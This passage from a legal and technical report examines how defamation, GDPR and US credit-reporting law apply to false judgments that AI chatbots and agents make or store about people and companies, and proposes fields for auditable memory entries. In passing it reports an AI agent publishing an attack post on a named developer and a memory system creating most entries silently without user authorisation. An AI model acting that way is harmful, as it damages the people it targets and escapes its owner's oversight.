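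Starbuck may also have trouble proving publication, which requires that someone other than him saw the 22 statements. According to Reuters (Brittain, 2025), Google says he misused its tools to make them hallucinate and hasn't named anyone who was misled. Starbuck describes two people who approached him after reading false claims, but doesn't name them, and his lawyer acknowledged in court that the missing names could become a problem. Adams rejected outright Google's argument that he must prove a recipient believed the statements. Unlike the court in Walters, she found that Delaware law doesn't require this.

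Keene had also complained to Google. He says he wrote three times in 2025 and that Google apologised each time, blaming an AI error. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his amended complaint, which alleges that on 15 June 2026 an overview again described him as serving a life sentence in prison in Butner, North Carolina. It also alleges that an overview called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" on 27 September, less than two weeks after Durkin's ruling. Bot Mutiny reports that the court treats Keene as a limited public figure, so he too must prove actual malice. Google hadn't responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

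Two other people who had complained got no ruling on this point. Starbuck says he repeatedly warned Meta that its chatbot was falsely connecting him with the Capitol riot and Holocaust denial. Meta settled, reportedly agreeing to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. The case of Jeffery Battle, whom Bing confused with a convicted terrorist, went to arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so the public may never learn whether Microsoft was at fault. It also generally requires both sides' agreement, so a developer would find it harder to send Lind's claim there if she had never accepted the developer's terms.

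Whether a complaint should make a developer liable is still open. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers note that courts traditionally judge fault at the time of publication, so a company's later failure to retract a statement proves little about what it knew when the statement appeared. That argument is weaker if the AI repeats the falsehood to someone else after the complaint. Developers can answer that a false association in the model weights is hard to remove, and that the next output may differ from the one they were warned about. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams knew of no binding case that required this.

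That answer is less convincing for an entry in persistent memory. If Corvane proves to the workshop that a wrong address on the order form caused the delay, the owner can find the word "unreliable" and delete it in a minute. Entries derived from it might remain, as they could in the workshop's six later bookings, but an owner who hadn't looked for them would struggle to claim reasonable care.

### What a company can recover

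Sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, noticed an increase in cancelled contracts late in 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers said they had read on Google about a lawsuit against the company by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. The company alleges that Google's AI overview cited several sources and that none supported the claim.

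One of the cancelled contracts was worth $150,000. The customer contacted Wolf River on 5 March 2025 and cancelled even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because of this loss and because Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure.

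The size of the loss is much less certain. The complaint describes specific lost business worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, but in March 2025 Wolf River estimated its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and in June it estimated total damages of between $110 million and $210 million. The company would have to show that the false overview caused those losses, rather than prices, competitors or a weaker market for solar panels. No court has tested the figures. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled only on where to hear the case, sending it back to Minnesota's courts because Google had waited too long to move it to federal court.

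Wolf River could connect its losses to the overview because customers told it what they had read. Corvane would have no such evidence if an agent left it off a list of carriers and the agent's owner never saw its name. Even if another customer's agent had received the accusation by message, Corvane would need that customer's records to show that it lost an order because of the message.

Some US states let a court presume harm from certain kinds of statement, such as an accusation of a serious crime or of dishonesty in business. This would help Corvane, but the rule varies by state. Adams notes that Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, doesn't presume damages in defamation cases but does accept evidence of emotional distress. Lind could offer such evidence, but Corvane couldn't because it is a company. In England, a company that trades for profit has to show that a statement caused or was likely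 to cause it serious financial loss.

The Supreme Court case Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders (1985) resembles Corvane's situation more closely than any of the AI cases. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-reporting company, told five subscribers that Greenmoss, a Vermont building contractor, was bankrupt. A former Greenmoss employee had filed for bankruptcy, and a teenager paid by Dun & Bradstreet to read court filings had attributed the case to Greenmoss. Dun & Bradstreet sent the subscribers a correction but refused to tell Greenmoss who they were. A jury awarded Greenmoss $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages. The Supreme Court upheld the award without requiring proof of actual malice, because a confidential credit report about one builder wasn't a matter of public concern.

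Similarly, an agent might tell five furniture makers, all potential customers of Corvane, that the company falsifies its records. Corvane would struggle to find out who had been told. The decision suggests that a false report can do harm and lead to a large award even when its audience is small and private. But Corvane would still have to prove fault, and it would first have to discover that the report existed.

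### German rulings on search summaries

A court in Munich has gone further than any American court. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "fraud scheme". The AI Overview began "Yes" and described the publisher as "known for dubious business practices", according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. It then listed features of the supposed fraud, including hidden subscriptions and demands for payments customers had already made. The AI had confused the publisher and a subsidiary with other companies suspected of fraud.

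PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes the decision of 28 May 2026. German law gives ordinary search engines limited liability because people need them to navigate the internet. The judges did not extend this protection to AI Overviews, which users can do without. They treated the overview as Google's own statement because it combined material from several pages into a new answer and only Google controls the system that writes it.

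They also pointed out that if Google weren't responsible, the publishers might have nobody to sue. Some of the false connections didn't appear on any of the cited pages, so the owners of those pages hadn't made them. The same would be true of many judgments in an agent's memory. The tracking page for the 3 March order showed only a late delivery, and it was the agent that concluded "unreliable" from it.

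Google argued that a label identifying the text as AI-generated was enough to warn readers. The judges disagreed, comparing the overview's users to people who read only the headlines on a newspaper's front page. The publishers had also complained on 2 February, and a search eight days later produced much the same text. The court issued a preliminary injunction, an urgent order made before a full trial, prohibiting Google from repeating the claims. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000. Google could appeal the order.

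The Munich order covers both the phrase about disreputable business practices and the specific accusations. An American court might have considered the phrase too vague to be a fact if it had appeared alone, but the overview followed it with details that anyone could check. In September 2025, by contrast, a Frankfurt court rejected a case that plastic surgeons had brought over an overview of a medical procedure. The court found that the text wasn't false when read in full, but accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview.

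### Who answers for an agent's statement

An AI agent isn't a legal person and has no money, so Corvane would have to sue the developer, the owner, or an operator, meaning a business that offers an agent to the public under its own name. The law is clearest about operators, at least in Canada. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the chatbot on its website had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own words. That case was about misleading a customer, but Reingold and colleagues think Canadian courts could apply the same reasoning to defamation.

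The best argument for holding developers responsible is that they decide how an agent works. A developer writes the instructions that turn a delivery record into an opinion, and it can add a check before the agent sends an accusation to a stranger. An individual owner usually can't do either. Developers also profit from every user and can spread the cost of mistakes among them, whereas a single court judgment could bankrupt an owner such as a small workshop.

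Developers reply that they don't control what users ask for or what the model produces. This argument is stronger for agents than for search summaries, because the owner chooses the agent's task, supplies one side of a dispute and may give instructions that the developer never sees. Meta has announced a version of Muse whose memory Meta can't read. The developers of OpenClaw, the free software behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, don't run their users' agents.

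In the United States, developers might also rely on Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. *Can AI Libel You?*, a discussion between law professors Volokh and Bambauer, argues that the law does not protect developers from liability for content an AI generates. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers consider the matter unsettled. An agent's memory could contain both other people's words and text the AI generated. If the agent copied a customer's review of Corvane word for word, the developer would have some basis for arguing that someone else wrote it. That argument would be much weaker if a model read the review and then wrote "Corvane is careless".

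Owners often don't know what their agent has written, and they can offer this as a defence. The owner of MJ Rathbun says they didn't know what the agent had written in its attack on Shambaugh, but they had told it to blog about its dealings with other developers. Reingold and colleagues discuss a matching incident and suggest that a Canadian court could hold owners liable if they give an agent goals that make such a post more likely or fail to add safeguards. Under American law, leaving an agent to publish about real people for days without reading its posts could be evidence of negligence.

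Corvane wouldn't have to choose between the agent's owner and its developer. Defamation law has long allowed claims against both the author of a statement and those who help publish it, so a court could hold the owner responsible for the instructions and the developer for a missing safeguard. That seems fairer than holding either one responsible for everything. Shambaugh would still have little remedy, because the owner is anonymous and the agent ran on free software.

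Suing an owner may be easier in one respect because, as Quinn Emanuel's lawyers point out, people who republish AI falsehoods leave a record of what they asked, what they received and what they did next. If the workshop's owner read about the wrong address in April and told the agent in May to keep warning other customers about Corvane, the agent's logs would contain both messages.

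## Legal rights against a judgment that stays in memory

Suppose the workshop's agent never repeats its opinion of Corvane Freight to anyone. Before each booking, it reads "unreliable" in its memory and chooses another carrier. After six bookings Corvane has lost money, but it can't sue for defamation, which requires a statement to a third person. Injurious falsehood, a related claim for lies that damage a business, has the same requirement.

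There are good reasons for these rules. A reputation is what other people think of someone, and a private note doesn't change that. People also need to be able to write down a suspicion without defending it in court, and a buyer is generally free to drop a carrier for a weak reason. But courts developed the rules for people, who usually know what opinions they hold, whereas an agent's owner may never have read the entry that determines each booking.

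A right to see and correct the entry would help Corvane and Mara Lind more than damages would. European law gives that right to Lind but not to Corvane. American law usually gives it to neither, although a job applicant may have it.

### Credit files that nobody sent

In 2011, a car dealership in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a Nissan on credit because his name was supposedly on a government "terrorist list". The Los Angeles Times's *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some* (2021) reports that his name was similar, but not identical, to one on the list. The alert came from a report by the credit bureau TransUnion. Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a US law on reports about individuals, on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. A jury awarded them about $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million.

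In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the Supreme Court overturned that award. Federal courts can award damages only to people who have suffered a concrete injury. According to Courthouse News, 1,853 people met this test because TransUnion had sent their reports to third parties. The other 6,332 also had misleading alerts in their files, but TransUnion sent none of those files to a potential creditor during the seven months the lawsuit covered. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared an unsent file to a defamatory letter that the writer keeps in a desk drawer.

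The vote was 5–4, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Elena Kagan each wrote a dissent. Thomas argued that Congress had given every person in the lawsuit a right to fair treatment of their file, and that violating that right was a sufficient injury.

Under the ruling, people who never test whether a file is hurting them can lose their case. Orrick's *Judge dismisses FCRA credit reporting dispute, rejects ‘futility exception’* (2026) describes a woman who said a defaulted student loan on her file was opened without her consent. She had never applied for credit because she assumed lenders would refuse her. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed her case because nobody outside the credit agencies had seen the report.

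Kavanaugh's comparison suits a credit bureau better than an agent. A bureau's file causes harm when a lender reads it, whereas the workshop's agent reads its own file and acts on it. Corvane's six lost orders would be an ordinary financial loss, which federal courts accept as a concrete injury, but the company would have difficulty finding a law that the workshop had broken.

TransUnion matters more if Lind discovers the entry before it has harmed her. *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision* (2021), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that a risk of future harm may support a request for a court order, but not a claim for damages. State courts may also be more open to her claim. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports a California ruling that people suing under the FCRA in state court need no concrete injury, though the state's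 appeal courts disagree on this.

### A false report to five subscribers

Unlike TransUnion's unsent files, the false bankruptcy report in Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders (1985) reached five outside subscribers. Their contracts prohibited them from passing it on, but the builder still won. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dun and Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc* explains that three justices joined the main opinion and two more agreed with the result.

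Greenmoss's owner learned of the report during a visit to the bank, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc*. This was luck, because a human banker had read the report and happened to mention it. If the bank's AI agent had read it instead and quietly lowered the builder's credit limit, Greenmoss might never have known whom to sue.

Private reports also have some protection. In *Gelman v. Dun & Bradstreet, Inc.*, a New York court ruled against a man who sued over a confidential report to subscribers. The company had acted in good faith, and competent staff had prepared the report from sources they believed to be reliable. Those conditions would be harder to meet if an agent stored an owner's complaint as fact and passed it to other customers.

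### Does telling the owner count as publication?

The most common case falls between silence and a report to subscribers. The agent tells the workshop's owner, "I avoided Corvane because Mara Lind mishandled the 3 March delivery." One person has now read the accusation, and whether this counts as publication probably depends on whom Lind sues.

If she sues the workshop, its lawyers can argue that the agent is the workshop's own tool, so the workshop hasn't communicated the judgment to anyone else. TransUnion supports that argument. According to the American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Torts Restatement*, the court rejected an argument that the bureau had published the files internally, because courts traditionally didn't treat disclosures within a company as publication.

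That tradition isn't universal. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, treats a statement from one employee to another as publication in its second Restatement, a summary of US defamation law. An English court reached a similar result in Pullman v. Hill (1891), where a manager had dictated a defamatory letter to a clerk. Under that approach, Lind would have a better case if the agent sent its note to the workshop's warehouse manager as well as the owner. But the workshop could still claim privilege, since both need to know about carriers.

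The argument changes if Lind sues the developer, because the agent's owner is then a separate person who has received a statement from the developer's product. In Walters v. OpenAI, ChatGPT gave its false summary only to the journalist who asked for it, and the court ruled for OpenAI on other grounds. The developer could reply that it only supplied a tool for keeping notes, like a word processor, and this reply is stronger if the developer can't read the notes.

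Unlike a word processor, an agent can reach its own conclusions about people. If the owner says "Lind lied" and the agent later repeats it to the owner, Lind's reputation is no worse than before. But if the agent concludes on its own from her emails that she lied, the owner first hears the accusation from the agent. Lind's case against the developer is therefore stronger the more the model has added.

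When no human reads the entry, there is probably no publication under any of these rules. The American Law Institute quotes the court's requirement that a defendant have "brought an idea to the perception of another", and software is not another person. The case is harder if the workshop's agent warns another furniture maker's agent, which then stops buying from Corvane without any human seeing the message. Corvane could argue that a business which lets software make its purchases should count as knowing the information its software holds. The defendant could answer that a reputation exists only in people's minds. Earlier lawsuits over false AI statements offer little help because they concern text written for people to read.

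Lind would also need evidence. Frazier and Joseph list subpoenas among the risks users face when an agent's memories are kept for a long time. A subpoena might be Lind's only way to see the entry, but she would usually have to sue first, and she couldn't describe in her lawsuit a statement she had never seen.

### Opinions as personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identified or identifiable living person, whether or not anyone else has read it. Its main duties fall on the "controller", which is whoever decides why and how to use the data. If the workshop were in the EU, it would normally be the controller of its agent's notes on Lind. The developer might also be a controller if it used the notes for its own purposes.

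Under EU law, an opinion about a person counts as that person's personal data. The EU's Court of Justice decided this in Nowak (2017), after Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his marked paper. The court ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. The legal definition covers "any information" about a person, which includes opinions and assessments that relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect. A memory entry such as "Mara Lind mishandled the 3 March delivery" clearly meets that test. The court also described the comments as the examiner's own data, so the agent's owner may have an interest in the entry as well.

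Lind could ask the workshop for a copy of what its agent has stored about her, and would normally get an answer within a month. She could also ask where the information came from. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the court ruled that people can generally demand the names of those who received their data. Dun & Bradstreet had refused to give Greenmoss such names.

She could then demand correction of inaccurate data, and the workshop would have to pass the correction on to anyone it had sent the data to, unless this was impossible or took disproportionate effort. She could demand erasure only in some cases, such as when the workshop no longer needed the entry or had no lawful basis for keeping it, and the workshop could keep records it needed for a legal claim. If the workshop relied on its own business interest as the legal basis for the entry, Lind could also object to its use,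 and the workshop would have to stop using it unless it had compelling grounds to continue.

All this assumes that Lind knows to ask. The GDPR requires controllers to tell people that they are using their data, usually within a month if the data came from someone else. There are exceptions, including one for disproportionate effort, and a small workshop is unlikely to write to every account manager its agent has made a note about. Lind could send the same request to every customer who has stopped booking Corvane, but few people would do that after losing an order.

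There are reasonable objections to such broad access. A timber dealer who sends false invoices could use a request to learn that a customer suspects him. Owners may also stop recording useful doubts if anyone can read them. The GDPR partly addresses these concerns by letting controllers withhold material whose disclosure would harm other people's rights. National laws can also restrict access to protect criminal investigations.

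Compensation is harder to get than a copy. In another 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the company had used statistics to guess which political party a man supported. It didn't share the guess with anyone, but he was offended and asked for €1,000. The court decided that a breach of the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle someone to compensation. He had to prove that he had suffered harm, though the harm didn't have to meet a minimum level of seriousness. Someone in the same position as the 6,332 people in the TransUnion case might therefore get compensation in Europe if they could show that the file had distressed them.

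### When is an opinion inaccurate?

Lind can ask the workshop to correct a wrong delivery date. It is harder to get the word "mishandled" changed, because the owner may sincerely believe it. In Nowak, the court said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An exam candidate can't use the right of correction to fix his wrong answers, because the paper exists to record what he knew at the time. But he could demand a correction if his paper had been mixed up with another candidate's, or if the comments didn't record the examiner's real assessment.

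An agent can make errors similar to both of these in its memory. It may file a complaint about Corvane Logistics under Corvane Freight, or record the owner's "I was annoyed with Lind" as "Lind is dishonest". In each case, Lind could call the entry inaccurate without proving that she is good at her job.

The UK's data protection regulator, which applies a British version of the GDPR, advises that an opinion isn't inaccurate just because its subject disagrees with it. It says the record should make clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose opinion it is. If the opinion turns out to rest on inaccurate facts, the record should show that too. By that standard, an entry should read "The owner thought Lind mishandled the delivery; the workshop had supplied the wrong address." An entry with only "mishandled" would fail, as would one from a memory system that stores evaluations and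 facts as the same type of statement.

This protects Lind against a misleading record but not against a harsh opinion. The workshop could correct the facts, keep a note that it prefers not to deal with her, and continue to book other carriers.

### Decisions based on a score

The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person must be able to ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

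A company could once try to avoid this rule by calculating a score and leaving the decision to another company. The German credit agency SCHUFA gave a bank a score for a woman who wanted a loan, and the bank turned her down. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise, both companies might have avoided responsibility, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA hadn't refused the loan.

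By the same reasoning, a decision may still count as automated even though the owner clicks "approve", if the owner always follows the agent's assessment. Suppose the workshop's agent leaves an applicant off a shortlist because its memory contains a year-old note that he "seemed evasive" on the phone. The applicant would have a strong argument that this was an automated decision with a significant effect on him. Lind's argument would be weaker, because the workshop's decision not to book Corvane affects her only indirectly.

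In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what people can learn about automated decisions, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. If an agent kept the judgment "evasive" but no record of the phone call behind it, its owner couldn't give such an explanation.

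The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, a controller could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A workshop might use this argument against Lind if she wanted the entry mainly to win back a customer. The package would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree to the package before it could take effect.

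### Households and companies

The GDPR doesn't cover what individuals do with personal data in purely personal or household activities. When a ChatGPT user says not to bring up Stan again, Stan can't demand a copy of the note from that user. But the exemption is narrow. In 2014, the Court of Justice decided that a Czech homeowner couldn't rely on it for a security camera that also filmed the street. The exemption also excludes businesses such as the workshop, and posts about someone on a website that anyone can read, like MJ Rathbun's.

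The exemption also protects only the user. A developer that processes the data for a household must still comply, so Stan could write to OpenAI. If Meta held his data in the version of Muse that it can't decrypt, however, it could argue that it can't find him in the user's memory. The GDPR excuses a controller from most requests if it can show this, so Stan might have nobody to ask. This may be acceptable to protect the user's privacy, since few people would want their friends to have a right to read their diaries. Unlike a diary, though, an agent can use what it stores to answer emails or negotiate prices, and the privacy argument becomes weaker as the agent does more.

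Companies have none of these rights, because the GDPR protects only living people. Lind could ask for the sentence about her handling of the delivery, but Corvane couldn't demand a copy of "Corvane Freight is unreliable". A self-employed haulier trading under his own name could usually demand such a copy, but one with a registered company and three employees would have no such right, even though he could be just as vulnerable.

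### Complaints about ChatGPT

In April 2024 the Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb complained to Austria's regulator that OpenAI had broken the accuracy rule. It filed the complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had said that it couldn't correct the date, only block information about the person. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) discusses the complaint but reports no outcome.

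In March 2025, noyb sent the second complaint, about a much worse falsehood, to Norway's regulator. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it told him that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after it began searching the web, but noyb argued that the false data could still be inside the model. It asked the regulator to order the data deleted and to fine OpenAI.

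Holmen would have struggled to sue for defamation, since he was the only known reader of the answer. Under the GDPR he needed only to show that OpenAI was processing false data about him. Both complaints concern what a model produces from its weights, not entries in persistent memory.

### When a file becomes a consumer report

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. California comes closest. Its law gives people the right to see and correct their personal information, including inferences about them, but it mostly applies to large businesses and those that trade in data, so it usually wouldn't cover a small workshop.

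The FCRA applies nationwide but to a narrower set of files. It defines a consumer report as a communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on someone's character, general reputation, personal characteristics or creditworthiness. The report must also be used to help decide whether the person gets credit, insurance, a job or something else the law lists. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for money or as a non-profit cooperative, regularly assembles or evaluates information about individuals to supply such reports to third parties.

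The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) doesn't cover the stored judgment "Mara Lind mishandled the 3 March delivery." The judgment concerns her reputation, but the workshop doesn't supply reports to anyone and isn't considering her for a job. Even if the workshop sent the judgment to another business, the FCRA exempts reports that contain only the reporter's own "transactions or experiences" with the person. Corvane has no rights under the FCRA because it is a company, and the law defines a "consumer" as an individual.

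The answer could change if agents pooled their memories. If a developer let the agents of 500 workshops share notes on job applicants and charged each workshop a subscription, it would be collecting other people's experiences and selling them to employers, which is close to what the FCRA was written to regulate. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), which two job applicants filed against the hiring software company Eightfold, quotes the law's sponsor on a 1960s firm that held files on 45 million people. The files covered their drinking and "marital discords", and the information came largely from conversations with their neighbours.

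When the FCRA applies, an employer must give an applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. The applicant can dispute an error with the agency, which must investigate for free, usually within 30 days. The agency must check with whoever supplied the information, then correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or that it can't verify. If the dispute isn't resolved, the applicant can add a short statement to the file.

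A credit reporting agency can't just repeat what its source told it. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose credit report showed a growing debt after her card issuer had refunded the charges. She alleged that three agencies hadn't made a "reasonable reinvestigation" of her complaints, and a federal judge in Illinois let the case go ahead.

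This procedure works best for documented facts, such as a refund. A score of 2 out of 5 would be harder to dispute, because there may be no document that could prove it wrong. An applicant might have to challenge the facts that went into the score and hope that the score changes.

### The case against Eightfold

Job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in January 2026. They allege that its software collects information about people who apply for jobs with its customers, then scores them from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". According to the complaint, employers often look only at the highest scores, and applicants may never learn that Eightfold exists. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert". These scores and labels are, or closely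 resemble, stored judgments about named people, although the lawsuit doesn't concern an agent's persistent memory.

Kistler told the New York Times, "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me." She and Bhaumik have to prove that Eightfold supplied consumer reports without following the required procedures. The National Law Review notes that, unlike applicants suing for discrimination, they don't have to prove that the scores were biased. Each wilful violation can bring damages of $100 to $1,000, so a class of 10,000 applicants with one such violation each could receive $1 million to $10 million.

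Eightfold's main defence is that it sells software and doesn't supply reports. Its motion to dismiss, covered in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), describes a product that employers build into their own systems to analyse the information applicants have given them. By comparison, the maker of a spreadsheet doesn't become a credit bureau when an employer uses it to sort applications. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* supports Eightfold's view and argues that legislatures should write new rules for AI instead of letting courts stretch a law from 1970.

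The dispute about the facts may matter more. Eightfold told the court in July that it doesn't compile files on applicants from outside sources, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The complaint quotes Eightfold's marketing, which advertised "the profiles of more than 1 billion people" and listed LinkedIn and GitHub among its sources. If Eightfold used such profiles to score Kistler, the spreadsheet comparison fails. If it used them only to train a general model, which then read nothing but her application, it has a better argument.

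The applicants also rely on 2024 guidance in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that collecting data to train a scoring algorithm could make a company a reporting agency. The bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025, so the court will have to interpret the statute without it. The case has moved from a California state court to a federal one. On 1 October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the question as open.

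A ruling for the applicants wouldn't make every agent with a memory a reporting agency. An agent that remembers only its owner's dealings resembles the software Eightfold describes, while one that adds web searches, other customers' experiences and its own score is more like the product in the complaint.

### Are libel and data protection enough?

A website quoted Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, on whether an AI-generated Hagrid could replace the actor Robbie Coltrane in Harry Potter films. Binns had never spoken to the site, which also wrongly gave his university as Cambridge. He and the law professor Lilian Edwards suspect that a language model made up the quotation, and they use this case to ask what the law can do for someone in his position.

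They call libel "a potential, but not an ideal remedy". The rules differ from country to country, lawsuits are expensive, and the website's owner may be impossible to find. More importantly, Binns would probably win little money, and he wants the false statement to stop appearing. Data protection law offers correction and erasure, which a regulator can enforce without Binns having to pay for a lawsuit.

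It is disputed whether those rights apply to what a model itself stores. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that they don't, because a model stores fragments of words and mathematical relationships, not sentences about anyone. Binns and Edwards reply that encrypted and compressed files aren't readable either but still contain personal data. They concede that the commissioner may be right about people with no online presence, because a model can only attach guesses to their names. Days after their paper appeared, the EU's board of data protection regulators decided that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that each model must be assessed individually.

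Even if the rights apply, Binns and Edwards doubt that developers can fully comply. A filter on someone's name is easy to get around and hides true information. Removing data from a trained model can make it worse at other tasks. Developers might also face many requests. Google received about 3 million requests to remove search results in the first five years in which Europeans could make them.

That objection is much weaker for persistent memory, which is easier to edit. But persistent memory also makes false statements harder for their subjects to discover. Binns learned about his false quotation because someone showed him the website. If the workshop's agent had invented a quotation from Lind and stored it, nobody would have shown it to her. Data protection law suits a private judgment better because it doesn't depend on publication, but the subject has to start the process.

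Binns and Edwards recognise a wider version of this weakness, which is that both kinds of law rely on individuals to complain, so they propose a public duty not to let models pollute the shared stock of information through carelessness. That could help with false search summaries and invented quotations in the news. It would do less for Corvane, whose bad record never enters that stock. A duty to check stored judgments before acting on them would suit Corvane's case better, though it would add work for every small business that uses an agent.

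### What Lind and Corvane could demand

The table assumes that the workshop is a business in the place shown and that its agent has kept the judgment to itself.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Mara Lind** | A copy of the entries about her, with their source and any recipients. Correction of wrong facts, and in some cases erasure. Compensation if she proves harm. | Usually nothing from a small workshop. She could see and dispute the entry if it became part of a consumer report, for example when she applied for a job. |
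| **Corvane Freight** | Nothing under the GDPR. It could ask for a correction, but the workshop could refuse. | Nothing under the FCRA. It could ask for a correction, but the workshop could refuse. |
| **Either, if the agent tells an outsider something false and damaging** | A possible claim under national defamation law | A possible defamation claim, subject to proof of fault and to any privilege |

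## Auditing a memory and correcting a judgment

European law would let Mara Lind ask the workshop to correct what its agent has stored about her, but the workshop could do that properly only if it knew where the judgment came from. The workshop should also check for its own sake, since it can lose a good carrier over a wrong entry. Its owner may not have seen the entries. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, which found that the system had created 96% of them silently, without the user's authorisation.

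Researchers have built tools that trace and repair an agent's memory, and tested them on software records, invented companies and planted attacks. None of these tests used judgments about real people. The tests show whether a tool can find and remove information, but not whether it makes an agent fairer.

### What to record with a judgment

Ding and colleagues propose that an entry should carry seven things besides its content: who authorised it, where the agent may use it, whether it can change, which sources and steps produced it, which decisions it influenced, what kind of entry it is, and its date. Most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. A judgment about an outsider also needs an evidence count, a confidence level, an expiry date and a note of whether the subject has given their side. By that standard, the workshop's agent should have written this on 5 March:

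| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Corvane Freight (not Corvane Logistics) |
| Event | The delivery due on 3 March arrived on 5 March. |
| Sources | Order confirmation and tracking record |
| Evidence count | 1 of 1 orders late |
| Judgment | None, because one order is too few |
| Confidence | Almost certain that the delivery was late. Cause unknown. |
| Subject's side | Mara Lind has apologised and promised to find out what happened. No explanation yet. |
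| Written | 5 March, by the workshop's agent |
| Review | When Lind replies, or on 5 April |
| Expiry | 5 September, unless there are more orders |
| Permitted use | Choosing carriers. Do not send outside the workshop. |

This entry doesn't criticise Lind, because the agent had no evidence that she did anything wrong. It also separates confidence about the event from confidence about its cause, which a single score of 0.70 would combine. An agent should also store the time of an event separately from the time when someone mentioned it, as Latimer and colleagues designed Hindsight to do. If the owner complains in June about the March delivery, an agent with both dates can tell that there was no second delay.

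The expiry date should apply to the judgment and not to the order record, which the workshop needs for its accounts. A warning about false invoices should last longer than one about a late lorry.

A model that has to fill in a form can invent plausible answers, so ordinary software should copy the dates and order counts from the workshop's own system.

### Why the evidence has to stay

Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, used simple arithmetic to show why a memory should keep its sources. In one example, a model is adding up the cost of 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. It accepts a false claim that the pens cost $27 in total, and concludes that everything costs $55. Software then reduces the conversation to a short note. Later the model learns that the pen figure was wrong, but not what it should have been. It can work out the correct total, $46, if the note kept the prices, but not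 if the note kept only the $55 total.

Notes that kept only the conclusion were sometimes worse than no notes. Four of the eight models tested repeated the note's wrong total confidently, but declined to answer when their memory was empty. The other four declined in both cases until Kwon made them fill in a form with no option for "unknown". They then gave the wrong value 72% to 100% of the time with the note, and never with an empty memory.

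An agent that has stored only "Corvane is unreliable" is in the same position when it learns about the wrong address. A booking form that requires a reliability rating could make things worse, so the form should let the agent answer "unknown" or ask the owner.

Telling models to keep the source and drop the conclusion helped. They recovered the right answer in 49% to 88% of cases when a weaker model wrote the notes, and in all cases when a frontier model did. The method worked less well when the source was too long for the note, and it then failed without warning unless the note recorded that something was missing. This is a good reason to write "1 of 1 orders late" instead of "1 late order", since the first shows that the record is complete.

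### What developers' rules say about judging people

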